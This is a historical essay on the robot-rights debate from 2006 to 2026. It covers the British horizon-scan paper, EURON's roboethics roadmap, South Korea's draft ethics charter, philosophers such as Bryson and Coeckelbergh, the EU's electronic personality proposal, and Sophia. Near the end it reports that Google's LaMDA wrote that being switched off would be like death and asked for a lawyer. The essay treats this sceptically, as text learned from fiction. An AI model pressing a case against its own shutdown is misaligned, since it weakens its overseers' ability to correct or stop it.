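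A 700-word paper with few references is normal for a piece meant to provoke discussion. That defence is weaker against the complaint that the paper was badly researched, because the website had promised quality assurance. A provocation still needs to get its facts right, and the claim that states would be obliged to house robots prompted more jokes than critical discussion.

### The roboticists object

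Winfield, who headed the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, objected first. Speaking at the Hewlett-Packard laboratories in Bristol, he called robot rights "absurd, not in principle but in the 20 to 25 year timeframe mentioned", according to *Rights for robots?* (2007), a trade blog's report of 1 February. The paper's actual timescale was 21 to 50 or more years, as he noted on his own blog twelve days later. He argued that more processing power would not help. Computers could already simulate about as many neurons as a human brain has, he said, but this had not made them smart because researchers were decades from understanding how intelligence is organised. He expected no robot rights in his lifetime but "just possibly" in that of younger people. The consultants had given their much weaker claim one star and an open-ended date, so he and they disagreed less than his tone suggests.

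Winfield belonged to Walking with Robots, a network of robotics researchers and science communicators that ran public events. On 24 April 2007 it held a debate at the Dana Centre, part of the Science Museum in London. *What will the next 50 years bring in robotics research?*, an announcement by the network's funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (2007), listed four speakers: Winfield, Owen Holland of the University of Essex, Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London and Tony Hirst of the Open University. Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, was to chair. The announcement described the government paper as a starting point for discussing the limits of current technology, conscious robots, the licensing of robots and safety testing.

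Three of the five had already put their case to The Times. Its science editor, Mark Henderson (2007), reported it in *Human rights for robots?* before the debate. Holland attacked the paper's scholarship. It had five references, three of them to studies more than twenty years old and only one to research by a scientist working in the field. He called the paper "very shallow, superficial and poorly informed", and said he knew of nobody in the serious robotics community who would use the phrase "robot rights".

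His count of the references is the most damaging fact anyone produced against the paper. Old sources matter less for a legal argument, since much of the legal writing on robots dated from the 1980s, but they don't show what robots could do in 2006 or would soon be able to do. The British government seems to have used better-placed authors later. The chair of an academic robotics forum wrote its horizon scan on the subject, *Robotics Horizon* (Penders, 2014).

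Holland's claim about the phrase was weaker. Few roboticists worked on the question, but some serious ones had discussed it in public. Christensen, a leading roboticist, had talked about rights for robots in the Financial Times only four months before, and Rodney Brooks had written his essay on the subject in 2000.

Sharkey called machine consciousness "a bit of a fairytale". He said he wasn't certain that it would never happen, just as at seven he hadn't been certain that Santa Claus did not exist. He wanted a debate about the safety of robots due on the market in the next few years and about armies' growing use of robots. He was more even-handed in the research council's announcement, where he said that some researchers expected conscious robots in fifty years or more. Either way, he argued, machines might be making decisions that affected people's lives long before then.

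Winfield made the same point by separating autonomy from intelligence. "It is likely that we will have autonomous dumb robots very soon," he told Henderson. A robot that chooses its own path across a hospital ward can knock a patient over without being clever or conscious. In 2007 the blame for an injury clearly fell on the designer or operator. Winfield thought this might stop being clear once robots acted on their own, whether or not they had minds.

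### Was robot rights a distraction?

The scientists mainly objected that talk of robot rights drew attention away from these nearer problems. That would be true if newspapers had a fixed amount of space for robots and stories about rights used it up, but most of the evidence from these months suggests otherwise.

In commentary on the government paper, Boyle had also told viewers about a South Korean robot guard that could shoot on sight and a Pentagon plan for a flying "robot hitman". The roboticists' own network called its debate "Rights for Robots", and the first question in the publicity was whether a conscious robot would need the same rights as a human being, followed by questions about care of the elderly and robot soldiers. The organisers evidently expected the subject of rights to attract an audience. The scientists were able to discuss military robots and liability in The Times because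 they were attacking a paper about rights.

Fernando Barrio, the lawyer whose article for SCL criticised the paper for neglecting liability, then chose sex robots as his example because he might as well work in an area that "captures our attention". He asked whether a robot could commit rape under the Sexual Offences Act 2003, which requires the offender to be a "person". His first suggestion for closing the gap was to treat autonomous robots as persons, as the law already treats companies. Barrio thought robot rights esoteric, but the question of liability had led him to legal personhood, much as it led Lehman-Wilzig in 1981.

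The scientists have a point about the quality of the attention. The Times printed a list of film computers and robots beside its report, including Hal, Skynet and the robot Maria from *Metropolis* (1927). It described Maria as a slave leading a revolt against her human masters, though in the film she stirs up human workers. The list could easily have distracted readers from Winfield's point about dumb machines and left them thinking about the *Terminator* films.

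The protest brought a four-month-old paper back into the news, and the BBC discussed the debate on its *Today* programme. Unlike the December coverage, the new reports included named experts who rejected the idea and explained what worried them more, but they did not correct the earlier mistake. Henderson kept the condition that true artificial intelligence would have to come first, but he did not report the one-star rating. The scientists were mostly rebutting the claim that robots would soon be conscious or have rights, which the newspapers had made much more plainly than the consultants had.

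### From the Royal Society of Medicine to the House of Commons

Philosophers later took up the paper. On 15 January 2008, BioCentre held a symposium at the Royal Society of Medicine in London on whether artificial intelligence would change the meaning of human rights. The event page, *Robots & Rights*, opens with the government paper as background and lists it first among the recommended resources. BioCentre, too, wrote that the report had "predicted" a monumental shift, but it kept the report's condition that robots would first have to reproduce, improve themselves or become intelligent.

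The question in the title was better than those raised in most of the coverage. Human rights are usually understood to belong to people simply because they are human. Extending such rights to robots would require a different basis, such as the capacity to suffer or to reason. That basis would then apply to people too, and if it were reasoning, some of them, such as newborn babies, would have a weak claim. Spijkers had avoided this problem by basing his case on human dignity. Replying to a reader who asked whether he was a robot, he said he defended robot rights mainly because mistreating robots would be an assault on the dignity of humans. That argument would justify a rule against abusing robots, but it would not give robots a claim of their own.

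The symposium had three speakers. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, spoke on the ethics of artificial minds. Kerstin Dautenhahn of the University of Hertfordshire, who studied how people and robots interact, asked whether robots are "artificial beings" at all. Steve Torrance, a cognitive scientist with a doctorate in moral philosophy, called his talk "Robot Ethics: Fantasy or Necessity?" Holland and Sharkey had firmly answered a similar question the year before.

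The paper framed the evening's discussion, but these people were already interested in the subject. Torrance had worked on the philosophy of artificial intelligence for about 25 years and had recently edited special issues of two journals, one on machine consciousness and one on ethics and artificial agents. It is harder to judge whether the publicity drew in other academics.

Three months later, on 22 April 2008, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, which advises members on science, held a reception at the House of Commons with help from Walking with Robots. Christine Connolly reported in *Robotics research on display at the house of commons* (2008) that about a dozen members of the two Houses came. Sharkey told them about robots that fed and bathed old people in Japan, and worried that such robots would leave their users with less human company. He said that the United States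 had more military robots in Iraq than Britain had soldiers there, and he called for ethical rules covering robots that care for children and the elderly and robots that can kill. Connolly thought it was time to consider regulation, but she did not mention rights for robots in her account.

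## Robotics roadmaps and ethics charters, 2004 to 2007

In 2007, Sharkey and Winfield called for a debate about the robots that would soon be on sale. Roboticists in Italy and Japan had already been working on such a debate for three years, writing about safety, privacy and weapons. The European Robotics Research Network (EURON) stated that it had not examined robot rights. Its work still appeared in news stories about robot rights, largely because of a sentence on the first page of its introduction.

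### Two meetings in 2004

Gianmarco Veruggio, the president of a school of robotics in Genoa, coined the word "roboethics" in 2002 for the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots. He officially proposed it at the First International Symposium on Roboethics, which his school organised in Sanremo in early 2004. The school invited philosophers, lawyers, sociologists and anthropologists as well as roboticists. Veruggio wrote in his 2006 conference paper, *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, that naming a thing gives it reality.

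The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui found three attitudes among the roboticists. Some thought their work was purely technical and took no interest in ethics. Others cared about short-term matters such as helping the elderly, and a third group cared about long-term ones such as the gap between rich and poor countries. As she described it, even this third group was not worrying about robots with minds.

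That February a robot fair in Fukuoka, Japan, produced a World Robot Declaration, which EURON (2006) later reprinted. It set out three expectations for the next generation of robots: they would coexist with human beings as partners, assist people physically and psychologically, and contribute to a safe and peaceful society. All three, including the one that calls robots partners, concern what robots will do for people, not what people might owe to robots.

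### Fifty contributors and a ten-year limit

EURON already had a roadmap for robotics research over the next 20 years, and in 2005 it funded a companion roadmap on ethics. Veruggio's school held a workshop in Genoa from 27 February to 3 March 2006, and by July it had edited the results into a 42-page Roboethics Roadmap, marked "restricted circulation". More than 50 scientists and technologists contributed. The organisers had chosen the workshop's participants partly for their interest in applied ethics, so Cerqui's first group, those with no interest in ethics, was presumably missing.

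Most of the Roadmap covers robots by type, from factory arms and surgical systems to toys and weapons, and lists benefits, problems and recommendations for each. For humanoids, the contributors wanted operators to be able to limit a robot's autonomy when they could not guarantee that it would behave correctly. They also recommended hardware and software keys against illegal use, a recorder like an aircraft's black box, a serial number for every robot, and encryption for the data it collects. They worried that children would become attached to robots, and that people could use humanoids to control other people long before any humanoid became conscious.

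The Roadmap explained in a section on scope why it did not cover robot rights. It looked only a decade ahead, so it considered it "premature" to deal with the problems that would arise if robots developed consciousness, free will, emotions or a sense of dignity. For that reason it did not examine whether people should stop thinking of robots as slaves, or whether robots should have the "respect, rights and dignity we owe to human workers". It also limited itself to the ethics of designers, manufacturers and users, and excluded any ethics that a robot might have.

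Only the ten-year limit excludes robot rights. An ethics about the conduct of robot users could still include duties to robots, just as an ethics for farmers includes duties to animals. The limit only postpones the subject, because the contributors would have had no reason left to omit it if conscious robots had seemed likely by 2016.

They described these questions as "debated in literature", which could mean scholarship or fiction. Their reading list includes *R.U.R.*, Asimov's robot stories and Kurzweil, but not Solum, Lehman-Wilzig, Freitas or the Hawaii planners. Apparently, more than 50 people interested in the ethics of robots either had not come across the legal papers on robot rights or had not thought them worth listing.

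EURON touched on the excluded subject when it listed four views of what a robot is. The first is that robots are only machines. The second, which EURON credited to J. M. Galván, is that robots have an ethical dimension because technology is part of what distinguishes humans from animals. Third, the philosopher Luciano Floridi held that artificial agents can be both moral agents and moral patients without having minds, because people can act on them for good or evil. Fourth, J. Storrs Hall, who writes about the ethics of machines, expected robots to become a new species, morally better than its makers. EURON asked readers to consider all four views and did not choose between them.

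### The first alien intelligence

In the introduction, the contributors forecast that in the 21st century humanity would coexist with "the first alien intelligence we have ever come into contact with - robots", and called this "an event rich in ethical, social and economic problems". The forecast fits poorly with a ten-year limit and the claim that it was too early to discuss robot minds.

The two are consistent if "intelligence" has a very limited meaning. In the chapter on humanoids, the contributors explained that they were using the word operationally, for what a robot needs to carry out its tasks. They expected people to be living within a few years with robots that had "self knowledge and autonomy – in the engineering meaning of these words". An alien with that sort of intelligence might have no more inner life than a chess program. But readers meet the alien on page 5, before the definition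 on page 27.

The contributors opened dramatically because they wanted the public to discuss the ethics of robotics. They compared the field with nuclear physics and bioengineering, where scientists had faced the ethics of their work only after shocking events or public alarm, and they hoped to start earlier. They wanted parliaments and the mass media to take part, and one of their final recommendations was to promote popular discussion. A sentence about alien intelligence was a good way to start that discussion, but they could not choose what people would discuss.

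Veruggio repeated the sentence and the passage that excludes rights in his conference paper, as did Veruggio and Operto (2006) in *Roboethics*, a journal article from December. The sentence reached a much larger audience on 7 March 2007 in BBC News' *Robotic age poses ethical dilemma* (2007), a report mainly about South Korea. Under the subheading "Alien encounters", the BBC quoted it along with the line about an event rich in problems, but left out the words "we can forecast that". The journal article lacks the line about the event, so the reporter had probably seen the Roadmap or the conference paper. In both, the passage that excludes rights comes two pages later, but the BBC did not mention it. The report introduced the European work straight after the British paper's suggestion that robots might demand human rights.

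The BBC also called the Roadmap a set of guidelines, although its contributors had said it was not. *Robot Ethics Charter Expected* (2007), an article on the science fiction news site SFScope, then mixed up the two projects in the BBC's report. It presented the alien sentence as part of the Korean draft and gave April as the expected date for the Korean charter, the month the Europeans were due to present their work in Rome.

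On 8 August 2007, the American newspaper *The Christian Science Monitor* used the sentence to open its editorial *When robots roam the earth*. According to the editorial, EURON had concluded that robots would some day be intelligent enough, "even self-aware, in some sense", to count as a species of their own. This was J. Storrs Hall's view, one of four that EURON had listed. The phrase "in some sense" may be a remnant of the engineering definition.

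Much of the editorial was about armed robots and who would be responsible when a robot caused harm, which EURON had covered. The Monitor then asked whether a robot that was nearly indistinguishable from a child might stop being property and gain limited rights, and whether Congress might pass a "Robot Civil Rights Act of 2037". These questions start from a robot's resemblance to a person, which is weak evidence that it feels anything, as with David in *A.I.* The Monitor also gave a better reason for raising the subject, which was that thinking about when a robot would deserve rights could help people appreciate human rights.

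A reader who knew the Roadmap only from this editorial would have thought that European roboticists expected conscious robots and were preparing for their rights. EURON had put the alien in the introduction, the part newspapers usually quote, and the reservations further back.

Later in 2007, Veruggio dropped the reference to an alien in an article for The Engineer, a British trade magazine. The sentence now had humanity coexisting with "a new class of technological artefacts", which is more accurate and much less likely to attract press comment. He gave no reason for the change. He also insisted that roboethics is not the ethics of robots, because only a person with free will can have ethics, and robots have no free will. His argument rules out robots as moral agents but leaves open whether they could be moral patients.

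### What South Korea meant by abuse

The BBC's main story was that South Korea's Ministry of Commerce, Industry and Energy was drawing up a Robot Ethics Charter "to prevent humans abusing robots, and vice versa". A team of five that included futurists and a science fiction writer was working on it. Respectable institutions were asking science fiction writers for advice, although the writer's presence on the team helped to make the project sound like a stunt. In November 2007 the journal *Science* published *Robot Ethics*, an editorial it had commissioned from a novelist (Sawyer, 2007). Sawyer mentioned two robots from *Star Wars* and turned at once to a real armed drone, with which operators had bombed two people in Iraq that September.

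The ministry's interest was largely commercial. Reuters' *South Korean government outlines an ethical code that will protect robots* (2007) put state spending on robot research at $80 million a year. According to the Journal of Korean Electronics' *Robot Ethics Charter Due* (2007), the government wanted the country's robot industry to be among the world's top three by 2013. Sim Hag-Bong, who ran the ministry's robot division, said that the charter "reflects our determination to secure the upper hand in the field of service robots" (AFP, in Dawn's *S Korea on way to becoming full fledged robot producer*, August 2007). The government also hoped to see a robot in every home, which gave it good reason to reassure the public.

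English-language reports gave two versions of the ministry's explanation. In the BBC's version, the charter was necessary because robots "are expected to develop strong intelligence in the near future". In the trade journal's version, the charter anticipated the day when service robots "could become a part of daily life", a reason that would apply even to robots with little intelligence. The first version spread more widely. McGee's *A Robot Code of Ethics*, a column for the magazine *The Scientist*, combined the "strong intelligence" claim with a forecast of a robot in every household between 2015 and 2020. The BBC had attributed that forecast to a different ministry and had not suggested that those robots would be especially intelligent.

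By August, the charter's official aims were to keep humans in control of robots, prevent illegal use, protect the data that robots acquire, and make sure that people could identify and trace each machine. None of these aims gave a robot a claim against anyone. EURON's Roadmap had recommended the same five things for humanoids a year earlier. Engineers could have thought of some of them independently, but the lists match so closely that the Korean drafters had probably read the Roadmap, unless a reporter had confused the two documents, as SFScope did.

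The word "abuse" suggested that robots could be victims, though it can also mean misuse, as in drug abuse. Park Hye-Young, of the ministry's robot team, told AFP she worried that some people might treat androids "as if the machines were their wives", and that others might become addicted to them, as people did to the internet. Both examples are closer to misuse, and the human is the one at risk. But the summary of National Geographic News' *Robot Code of Ethics to Prevent Android Abuse, Protect Humans* (2007) paired human abuse of robots with abuse of humans by robots, which makes both sound like possible victims.

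One planned item looks more like protection for the machine. TechCentral.ie's *Korea draws up robo-ethics charter* (2007) reported that the charter would include ethical standards on "reconstructing and destroying robots". These standards could imply that a robot has an interest in staying intact, but they could equally be meant to stop owners from removing a robot's safety features or throwing it away with their bank details in its memory.

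Jong-Hwan Kim, one of the country's leading roboticists, clearly did have the robot in mind. He argued that robots would have "internal states such as motivation and emotion", so people should not abuse them and would have to look after them as they do pets. His conclusion depends on whether robots would feel these states. A programmer can label a number "loneliness" and make it rise whenever nobody is in the room, but letting it rise does not wrong the robot. If Kim meant states that the robot actually feels, his comparison with pets is reasonable, but someone would first have to show that the robot has such states.

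Kim's remark appeared in The Independent's *Bill of Rights for abused robots*, published the week before the Rome conference. The article said that "a robot rights movement is taking shape". Its evidence was the Korean charter and a conference where scientists planned to ask the European Commission for a committee on robot ethics. EURON had recommended something similar in the document that left out robot rights. The Independent mentioned Asimov's laws, as the Financial Times had, and expected the charter to be a version of them.

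The rest of the article covered sex robots, including a lingerie chain's joke about foreplay, and then military robots, which it said worried scientists most. As with the British paper, the headline was about rights but the story also covered weapons. The headline also told readers that a movement existed, though Kim was the only person in the story who argued for treating robots well for their own sake.

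Other writers went from the charter to robot rights without a headline prompting them. *I, Robot* (2007), a post on the law blog Dorf on Law, began with the BBC report and soon asked whether a robot could be intelligent but have no subjective sense of self, in which case people would do it no wrong by denying it rights. That is the right question to ask about whether robots deserve rights, and the ministry had not raised it. On Slashdot, goldaryn (2007) posted the BBC story the day it appeared, under the title *South Korea Drafting Ethical Code for Robotic Age*, and it drew 318 comments, fewer than BINA48's mock trial had. Even a specialist journal, *Industrial Robot*, reported in *Robots face the law in South Korea* (2007) that the government had drawn up rules "not for its citizens but for the robot population". But Sim's colleague Shim Hak-bong, or more probably Sim himself under another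 spelling, had told Reuters that the code was for robot users and manufacturers as well as robots.

Many of these reports relied on a few agency stories, so their number is poor evidence of how many people had looked into the charter. The *Industrial Robot* item repeats a quotation and a description of the drafting team from Reuters, which had filed the story under "Light / Amusing / Unusual / Quirky". The Korean trade journal's account closely matches The New York Sun's *S. Korea Mulls Ethics Code For Robots*, including the remark that the charter would delight science fiction fans, so it does not independently confirm that the ministry was following Asimov. Park had told AFP only that the guidelines "could" reflect Asimov's laws.

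### A charter that stayed a draft

Reports of the project's team and release date changed between March and August. In May Reuters described a task force of 12 scientists, doctors and psychologists. AFP's August report also gave the number as 12, but added robot developers to the list and named Kim Dae-Won, a professor at Myongji University, as the team's head. Neither report mentioned a science fiction writer. The team had probably grown since March, though the first reports may have been wrong. Reuters expected the charter to appear on the internet in early June and later in elementary school textbooks, but by August the team was promising it for the end of the year.

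Kim Dae-Won told AFP that "robot ethics are part of human ethics." He described the purpose as finding ways for humans and robots to coexist, not restricting robotics, which fell well short of a bill of rights for robots. The draft went slightly further than the official aims. It called for human-centred ethics and required robots to obey people and not injure them, but it also told users to respect robots as friends and forbade them to misuse robots or modify them illegally. Respect for a friend is closer to a moral claim than anything EURON recommended, but it is still far from a legal right, because a robot could not have enforced it in court.

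People who had no interest in rights also criticized the drafters. Min Young-Gi, of an association set up by robot manufacturers, wanted practical guidelines instead of "a broad, non-binding declaration". A student at Sogang University told Reuters that restraints would slow the technology down before anyone had built advanced robots. Kim Dae-Won acknowledged the most serious gap, which was that the charter would not cover military robots because questions of legal liability might hinder manufacturers. The charter would therefore exclude the Korean robot most likely to kill someone, a sentry with a machine gun that South Korea had unveiled the year before.

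Veruggio welcomed the project but expected it to take a long time. He wrote in The Engineer that a charter should contain answers, and roboethics was still identifying the questions. He seems to have been right. Hwang and Park's 2020 survey, *The Threat of AI and Our Response*, lists seven Korean ethics charters. The oldest is the ministry's text of March 2007, which Hwang and Park still called a "Draft of the Robot Ethics Charter" 13 years later. Korean researchers had proposed a revised version as recently as 2018, which makes it unlikely that the government had already adopted the original and put it in schoolbooks.

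Korean law provides for a charter. The decree on intelligent robots, in the version issued by the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources (2024), has an article on a Robot Ethics Advisory Committee and another on the content of a charter. These articles give a government a basis for writing a charter, but they don't show that any government completed one. In August 2026 the Korean ministries jointly issued a broader set of national AI ethics principles, *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (2026). The worries in its preface include overdependence on AI, lost jobs, disinformation and the burden on future generations. Like most of the ministry's worries in 2007, they are about people and the environment.

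The 2007 charter appears never to have taken effect. Reports that South Korea "has drawn up" rules for its robots were premature. The charter was a draft meant mainly to protect people, which weakens it as a precedent for robot rights.

### Japan's safety guidelines

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry published safety guidelines for next-generation robots in July 2007. They covered robots that would work near people, outside the fences that surround factory machines. The ministry asked manufacturers and suppliers to assess and reduce the risks. Engineers treat other dangerous machinery the same way, and the approach does not depend on whether the machine has a mind. The guidelines were advisory, as the Korean charter would have been if it had been finished.

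Japan's guidelines attracted much less attention abroad. Veruggio gave Japan's work on them one sentence in The Engineer, after a longer passage on Korea. The Christian Science Monitor's editorial, published the month after the guidelines, mentioned Japanese research into the effects of robots on society but not the guidelines.

The Korean announcement drew more coverage because it presented robots as possible victims, while the Japanese guidelines treated them only as hazards. It also gave journalists strong intelligence, androids as wives, a science fiction writer and the words "and vice versa" to write about. Practical importance had little to do with the difference in coverage. A manufacturer could use the Japanese guidelines to decide how heavy a robot's arm should be, or what should happen when the robot bumps into someone.

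## From newspaper story to research field and legislation, 2007 to 2026

After the headlines of 2006 and 2007, philosophers made robot rights a regular subject of academic debate, and ten years later politicians in Europe and Saudi Arabia took it up. By 2026 most people who argued about it were thinking of chatbots, which have no bodies, and several American states had passed laws barring any AI from becoming a legal person.

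### Is it wrong to mistreat a robot?

In 2008 Blay Whitby, who taught the ethics of technology at the University of Sussex, called for professional rules on the abuse of humanlike machines. In his article *Sometimes It's Hard to Be a Robot*, he worried about how this abuse might affect people. Someone who enjoys beating a robot with a human face might become more willing to beat a human, or might work off the urge harmlessly. Researchers had not settled the same question about violent video games, and Whitby thought designers should not wait for an answer before discussing what abuse their products would allow.

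David Levy, a chess master who had written a book on love and sex with robots, argued in *The Ethical Treatment of Artificially Conscious Robots* (2009) that if a robot behaved in every respect as though it were conscious, people should accept that it was and treat it well for its own sake. He added that adults who abused humanlike robots would teach children to treat other people the same way.

Levy's point about children doesn't require the robot to feel anything, so it gives the robot no claim of its own. It also depends on facts that Bartneck's experiments did not establish, because nobody checked whether the students who hit robots with hammers were crueller to people afterwards. Levy's point about behaviour does give the robot a claim, but a manufacturer can fake that kind of evidence.

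The philosopher Peter Singer and Agata Sagan worried about the opposite mistake, that people would overlook real feelings in robots. In a 2009 Guardian article quoted by Harris, they wrote that the human record with animals "gives no ground for confidence" that people would recognise sentient robots. People could make both mistakes at once, pitying a toy that feels nothing while ignoring a warehouse machine that suffers.

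### Bryson's case for robot servants

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson thought that people were already far too ready to feel obligations to machines. In the mid-1990s she had worked on a humanoid robot that did not function, and well-educated colleagues told her, unprompted, that it would be unethical to unplug it. In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) argued that manufacturers should build and sell robots as property, and that the law should treat robots as property too. She explained that "slaves" meant "servants you own", not people you own.

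Her main argument is that people are responsible for what robots do, because people decide to build every robot and either set its goals or choose how it will acquire them. If the law lets anyone blame the robot, the organisation that sent it out escapes responsibility. Bryson compared this to blaming the privates at Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American soldiers abused detainees, and excusing the commanders who had created the conditions there. In her more ordinary example, a train fails to make its scheduled stop at an unstaffed station at six on a Sunday morning, and nobody is there to apologise or order a taxi to the airport. The railway has saved a salary but lowered the standard of service passengers can expect.

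She also argued that people have limited time for relationships, so the hours they spend with a robot companion are often hours they would have spent with each other. She allowed for exceptions such as isolated old people, who are healthier with a dog and might benefit from a robot too.

Bryson partly blamed science fiction for her colleagues' attitude, naming *Star Wars*, *Blade Runner* and the *Star Trek* episodes about Data. In her experience, many fans believed that people owe something to anything that "perceives, communicates and remembers", a description that also fits an ordinary mobile phone.

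The weak point in her argument is her use of "moral agency" for the status of a being to whom people owe something, which most philosophers would call being a moral patient. She argues well that a robot should not take the blame for what it does, but people can still owe something to a being that nobody blames. For robots that might suffer, she relies on a separate claim that it would be wrong to build them. This is sensible, but like Solum's advice about dangerous machines, it doesn't help once somebody has ignored it.

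The philosopher Steve Petersen had suggested a way round the problem in 2007. He argued that people could build robots with minds without wronging them, as long as the robots really wanted to serve. Harris quotes him calling the subject "natural and engaging" because robot servants are so common in popular culture. The 2024 essay *AI rights will divide us* presents the usual objection, which is that engineering humans to want to be slaves would seem wrong even if they were happy. The comparison is hard to answer, though it is persuasive partly because it recalls human slavery, in which owners often claimed that their slaves were content.

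### Moral standing from relationships

Levy and Bryson both assume that people can decide what they owe a robot by finding out what kind of thing it is. Mark Coeckelbergh, a Belgian philosopher of technology, rejected this approach in a 2010 article, *Robot Rights?* The usual argument needs two premises: that any being with a certain property, such as the ability to suffer, deserves moral consideration, and that a given robot has that property. Philosophers disagree about which property matters, and nobody has a reliable way to detect the most likely candidates in a machine.

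Coeckelbergh proposed that the question of a robot's moral standing should start from how people and machines live together. A family names a dog and takes it in without first examining its nervous system. On his view, the dog's moral standing grows out of its life with the family, and a robot's could grow in the same way.

Coeckelbergh accurately describes how people behave, but pigs pose a problem for his view. A pig can probably suffer as much as a dog, yet nobody on a large farm names it or takes it into the house. If moral standing depended only on relationships, the farmer would owe the pig less than he would owe a pet dog, but most people who think about the comparison conclude that he treats the pig worse than he should. On this view, a company could also give a robot moral standing by designing it to be good company, while an equally sensitive machine in a locked room would have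 none.

David Gunkel, who defended a similar position in *The Machine Question* (2012) and *Robot Rights* (2018), had a partial answer. He drew on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that a person who meets another's face has an obligation before knowing anything about what the other is. Because the obligation comes from the encounter rather than custom, a farmer who looks at his pig might have one after all. But Levinas was writing about human faces, and his idea is little help in deciding whether a chatbot or a toaster has a face in the relevant sense.

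Gunkel also separated whether robots can have rights from whether they should. Bryson holds that they can, since a parliament could pass the necessary law at any time, but that they should not.

### The objection from human welfare

Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist, and Jelle van Dijk, a design researcher, thought the whole discussion was a mistake. In *Robot Rights? Let's Talk about Human Welfare Instead* (2020), they argued that a robot is not the kind of thing anyone could grant or deny rights to. In their view, people live through their bodies and among other people, and a robot is something they use to do so, like a hammer or a road. Asking what a robot deserves therefore separates it from the people who made it, profit from it and live with its effects.

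They also named problems they thought more urgent: biased software, loss of privacy, and low pay for the workers who label the data AI systems learn from. These harms fall mainly on people with little power, while most of the people debating robot rights are comfortable academics.

Sharkey had made a similar complaint about distraction in 2007. Birhane and van Dijk's version is stronger because they also explain why the topic might be confused, not merely premature. Their explanation would fail, however, if somebody built a machine that could suffer, since a horse is useful to people and still has interests. The complaint about distraction is more convincing as a criticism of how scholars spend their time than as an argument about what robots are. In 2024 Birhane and van Dijk published a longer attack on robot rights with Frank Pasquale, an American law professor who returned to the subject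 in 2026.

### What the European Parliament asked for

The first big public episode concerned physical robots. On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution on who should pay when a robot causes harm. It begins with Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and Čapek's robot as evidence that people have long fantasised about intelligent machines. The members also said that Asimov's Laws must apply to designers, producers and operators because nobody can convert the laws into machine code. In *A Call to Regulate Frankenstein* (2017), a writer for SCL was unsure "whether the 19th or the 21st century has inspired the legislator".

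The members then turned to insurance. Under existing law, an injured person could recover money by proving that a product was defective or that a human could have foreseen and prevented the harm. The members feared that neither could be proved when a robot learned from its own experience. They asked the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider" compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, limited liability for companies that paid into the fund, and a public register linking each robot to its fund.

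Electronic personality came last on the list. In the long run, the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Elsewhere in the resolution, the members stated that for now a human must be responsible. A robot would need money to pay for damage, so it would probably have to be able to own property. This is the only right the proposal clearly implies, and the robot would hold it for the sake of the people it injured. The members also defined a smart robot as having "at least a minor physical support", which suggests they were not thinking of chatbots.

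The resolution passed easily, although official counts differ. The European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, a summary of the procedure, gives 451 votes to 138 with 20 abstentions, while the Parliament's press office announced 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions. Reporters had already made the proposal sound stronger than it was. In January, after a committee vote, The Independent's *EU to vote on declaring robots to be ‘electronic persons‘* said that members had voted to propose "granting legal status to robots", although the committee had proposed that the Commission study the idea.

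On 5 April 2018, 156 experts in robotics, law and ethics sent the Commission an open letter against electronic personality. According to the technology news site TechSPARK, they wrote that the idea was based on an exaggerated view of what robots could do, and that science fiction and sensational press reports had encouraged it. They also argued that a legal status modelled on natural persons would give robots human rights, while one modelled on companies would imply that there were human beings behind the robot, directing it.

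Several British roboticists had made much the same complaint about the 2006 government paper. Noel Sharkey and Sanja Dogramadzi signed the letter. Dogramadzi, of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, where Alan Winfield also worked, said that an AI's creators are solely responsible for its actions.

The members had invited the complaint about science fiction by opening with Frankenstein, but science fiction explains the electronic personality clause poorly. The clause gives robots a duty to pay compensation, not the freedom they want in fiction. It more closely resembles Karnow's "electronic personalities" of 1994, which he also proposed to settle liability. A better objection is that a robot with its own small fund could limit how much its victims collect from a rich manufacturer. Wendell Wallach had warned Soskis in 2004 that companies might promote the autonomy of computers for that reason.

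The Commission never proposed electronic personality. In October 2020 the Parliament itself resolved that AI systems did not need legal personality. In 2024 the European Union adopted new product liability rules that count software as a product. The rules cover products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and they let victims claim compensation from companies without a decision on the legal status of robots.

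### Did Sophia become a citizen?

Saudi Arabia announced the citizenship of Sophia, a robot built by Hanson Robotics of Hong Kong, at an investment conference in Riyadh on 25 October 2017. Sophia has a rubbery human face, and the back of its head is transparent. When its interviewer on stage raised the dangers of AI, it gave a reply that somebody had probably written for it, telling him he had been watching too many Hollywood films.

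The announcement seems to have had no legal effect. Saudi officials do not appear to have published a decree or explained which rights and duties Sophia had acquired. Foreigners normally have to live in Saudi Arabia for years before they can become citizens, but Sophia had just arrived for a conference. Hanson Robotics continued to treat the robot as its property and showed it at events around the world. The conference was meant to attract investors in technology, and the citizenship brought the event worldwide publicity at almost no cost.

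### A chatbot and its lawyer

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, told The Washington Post that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. A language model produces text by predicting which words should come next. Lemoine had been checking LaMDA for hateful speech. In their conversations it wrote that being switched off would be like death for it, and Lemoine said he had found it a lawyer at its request. Google replied that its reviewers had found no support for his claim, and dismissed him in July.

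The story resembles the 2003 mock trial, in which the imaginary computer BINA48 emailed lawyers to save its life. This time a real program had produced the plea, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because language models learn from enormous quantities of human writing, including many stories about machines that do not want to die. Lemoine also pointed the program towards fiction when he discussed Asimov's third law with it and told it that it reminded him of Johnny 5, the robot in the film *Short Circuit* (1986). Scriven had proposed in 1960 to teach a robot English and then ask it whether it was a person, but LaMDA's training had taught it the kinds of answer that robots give in stories as well as English.

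Soskis had expected the first serious candidate for rights to be a descendant of Kismet. LaMDA had no face, fur or movable eyebrows, but its words alone convinced Lemoine that it should be considered for rights. From then on the public debate was mostly about chatbots, and people continued to use "robot rights" and "AI rights" for much the same question.

Some of the public agreed that AIs should have rights. *AI rights will divide us* cites an American survey in which 38% favoured giving AIs some legal rights and more than half were against it. Agreeing with a survey question takes little effort, so this is weak evidence of a movement. In August 2025, however, The Guardian reported on a campaign group, the United Foundation of AI Rights, which Michael Samadi, a Texas businessman, had founded with a chatbot called Maya. Samadi was serious about his group, unlike Pete Remine, whose 1999 society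 was a joke.

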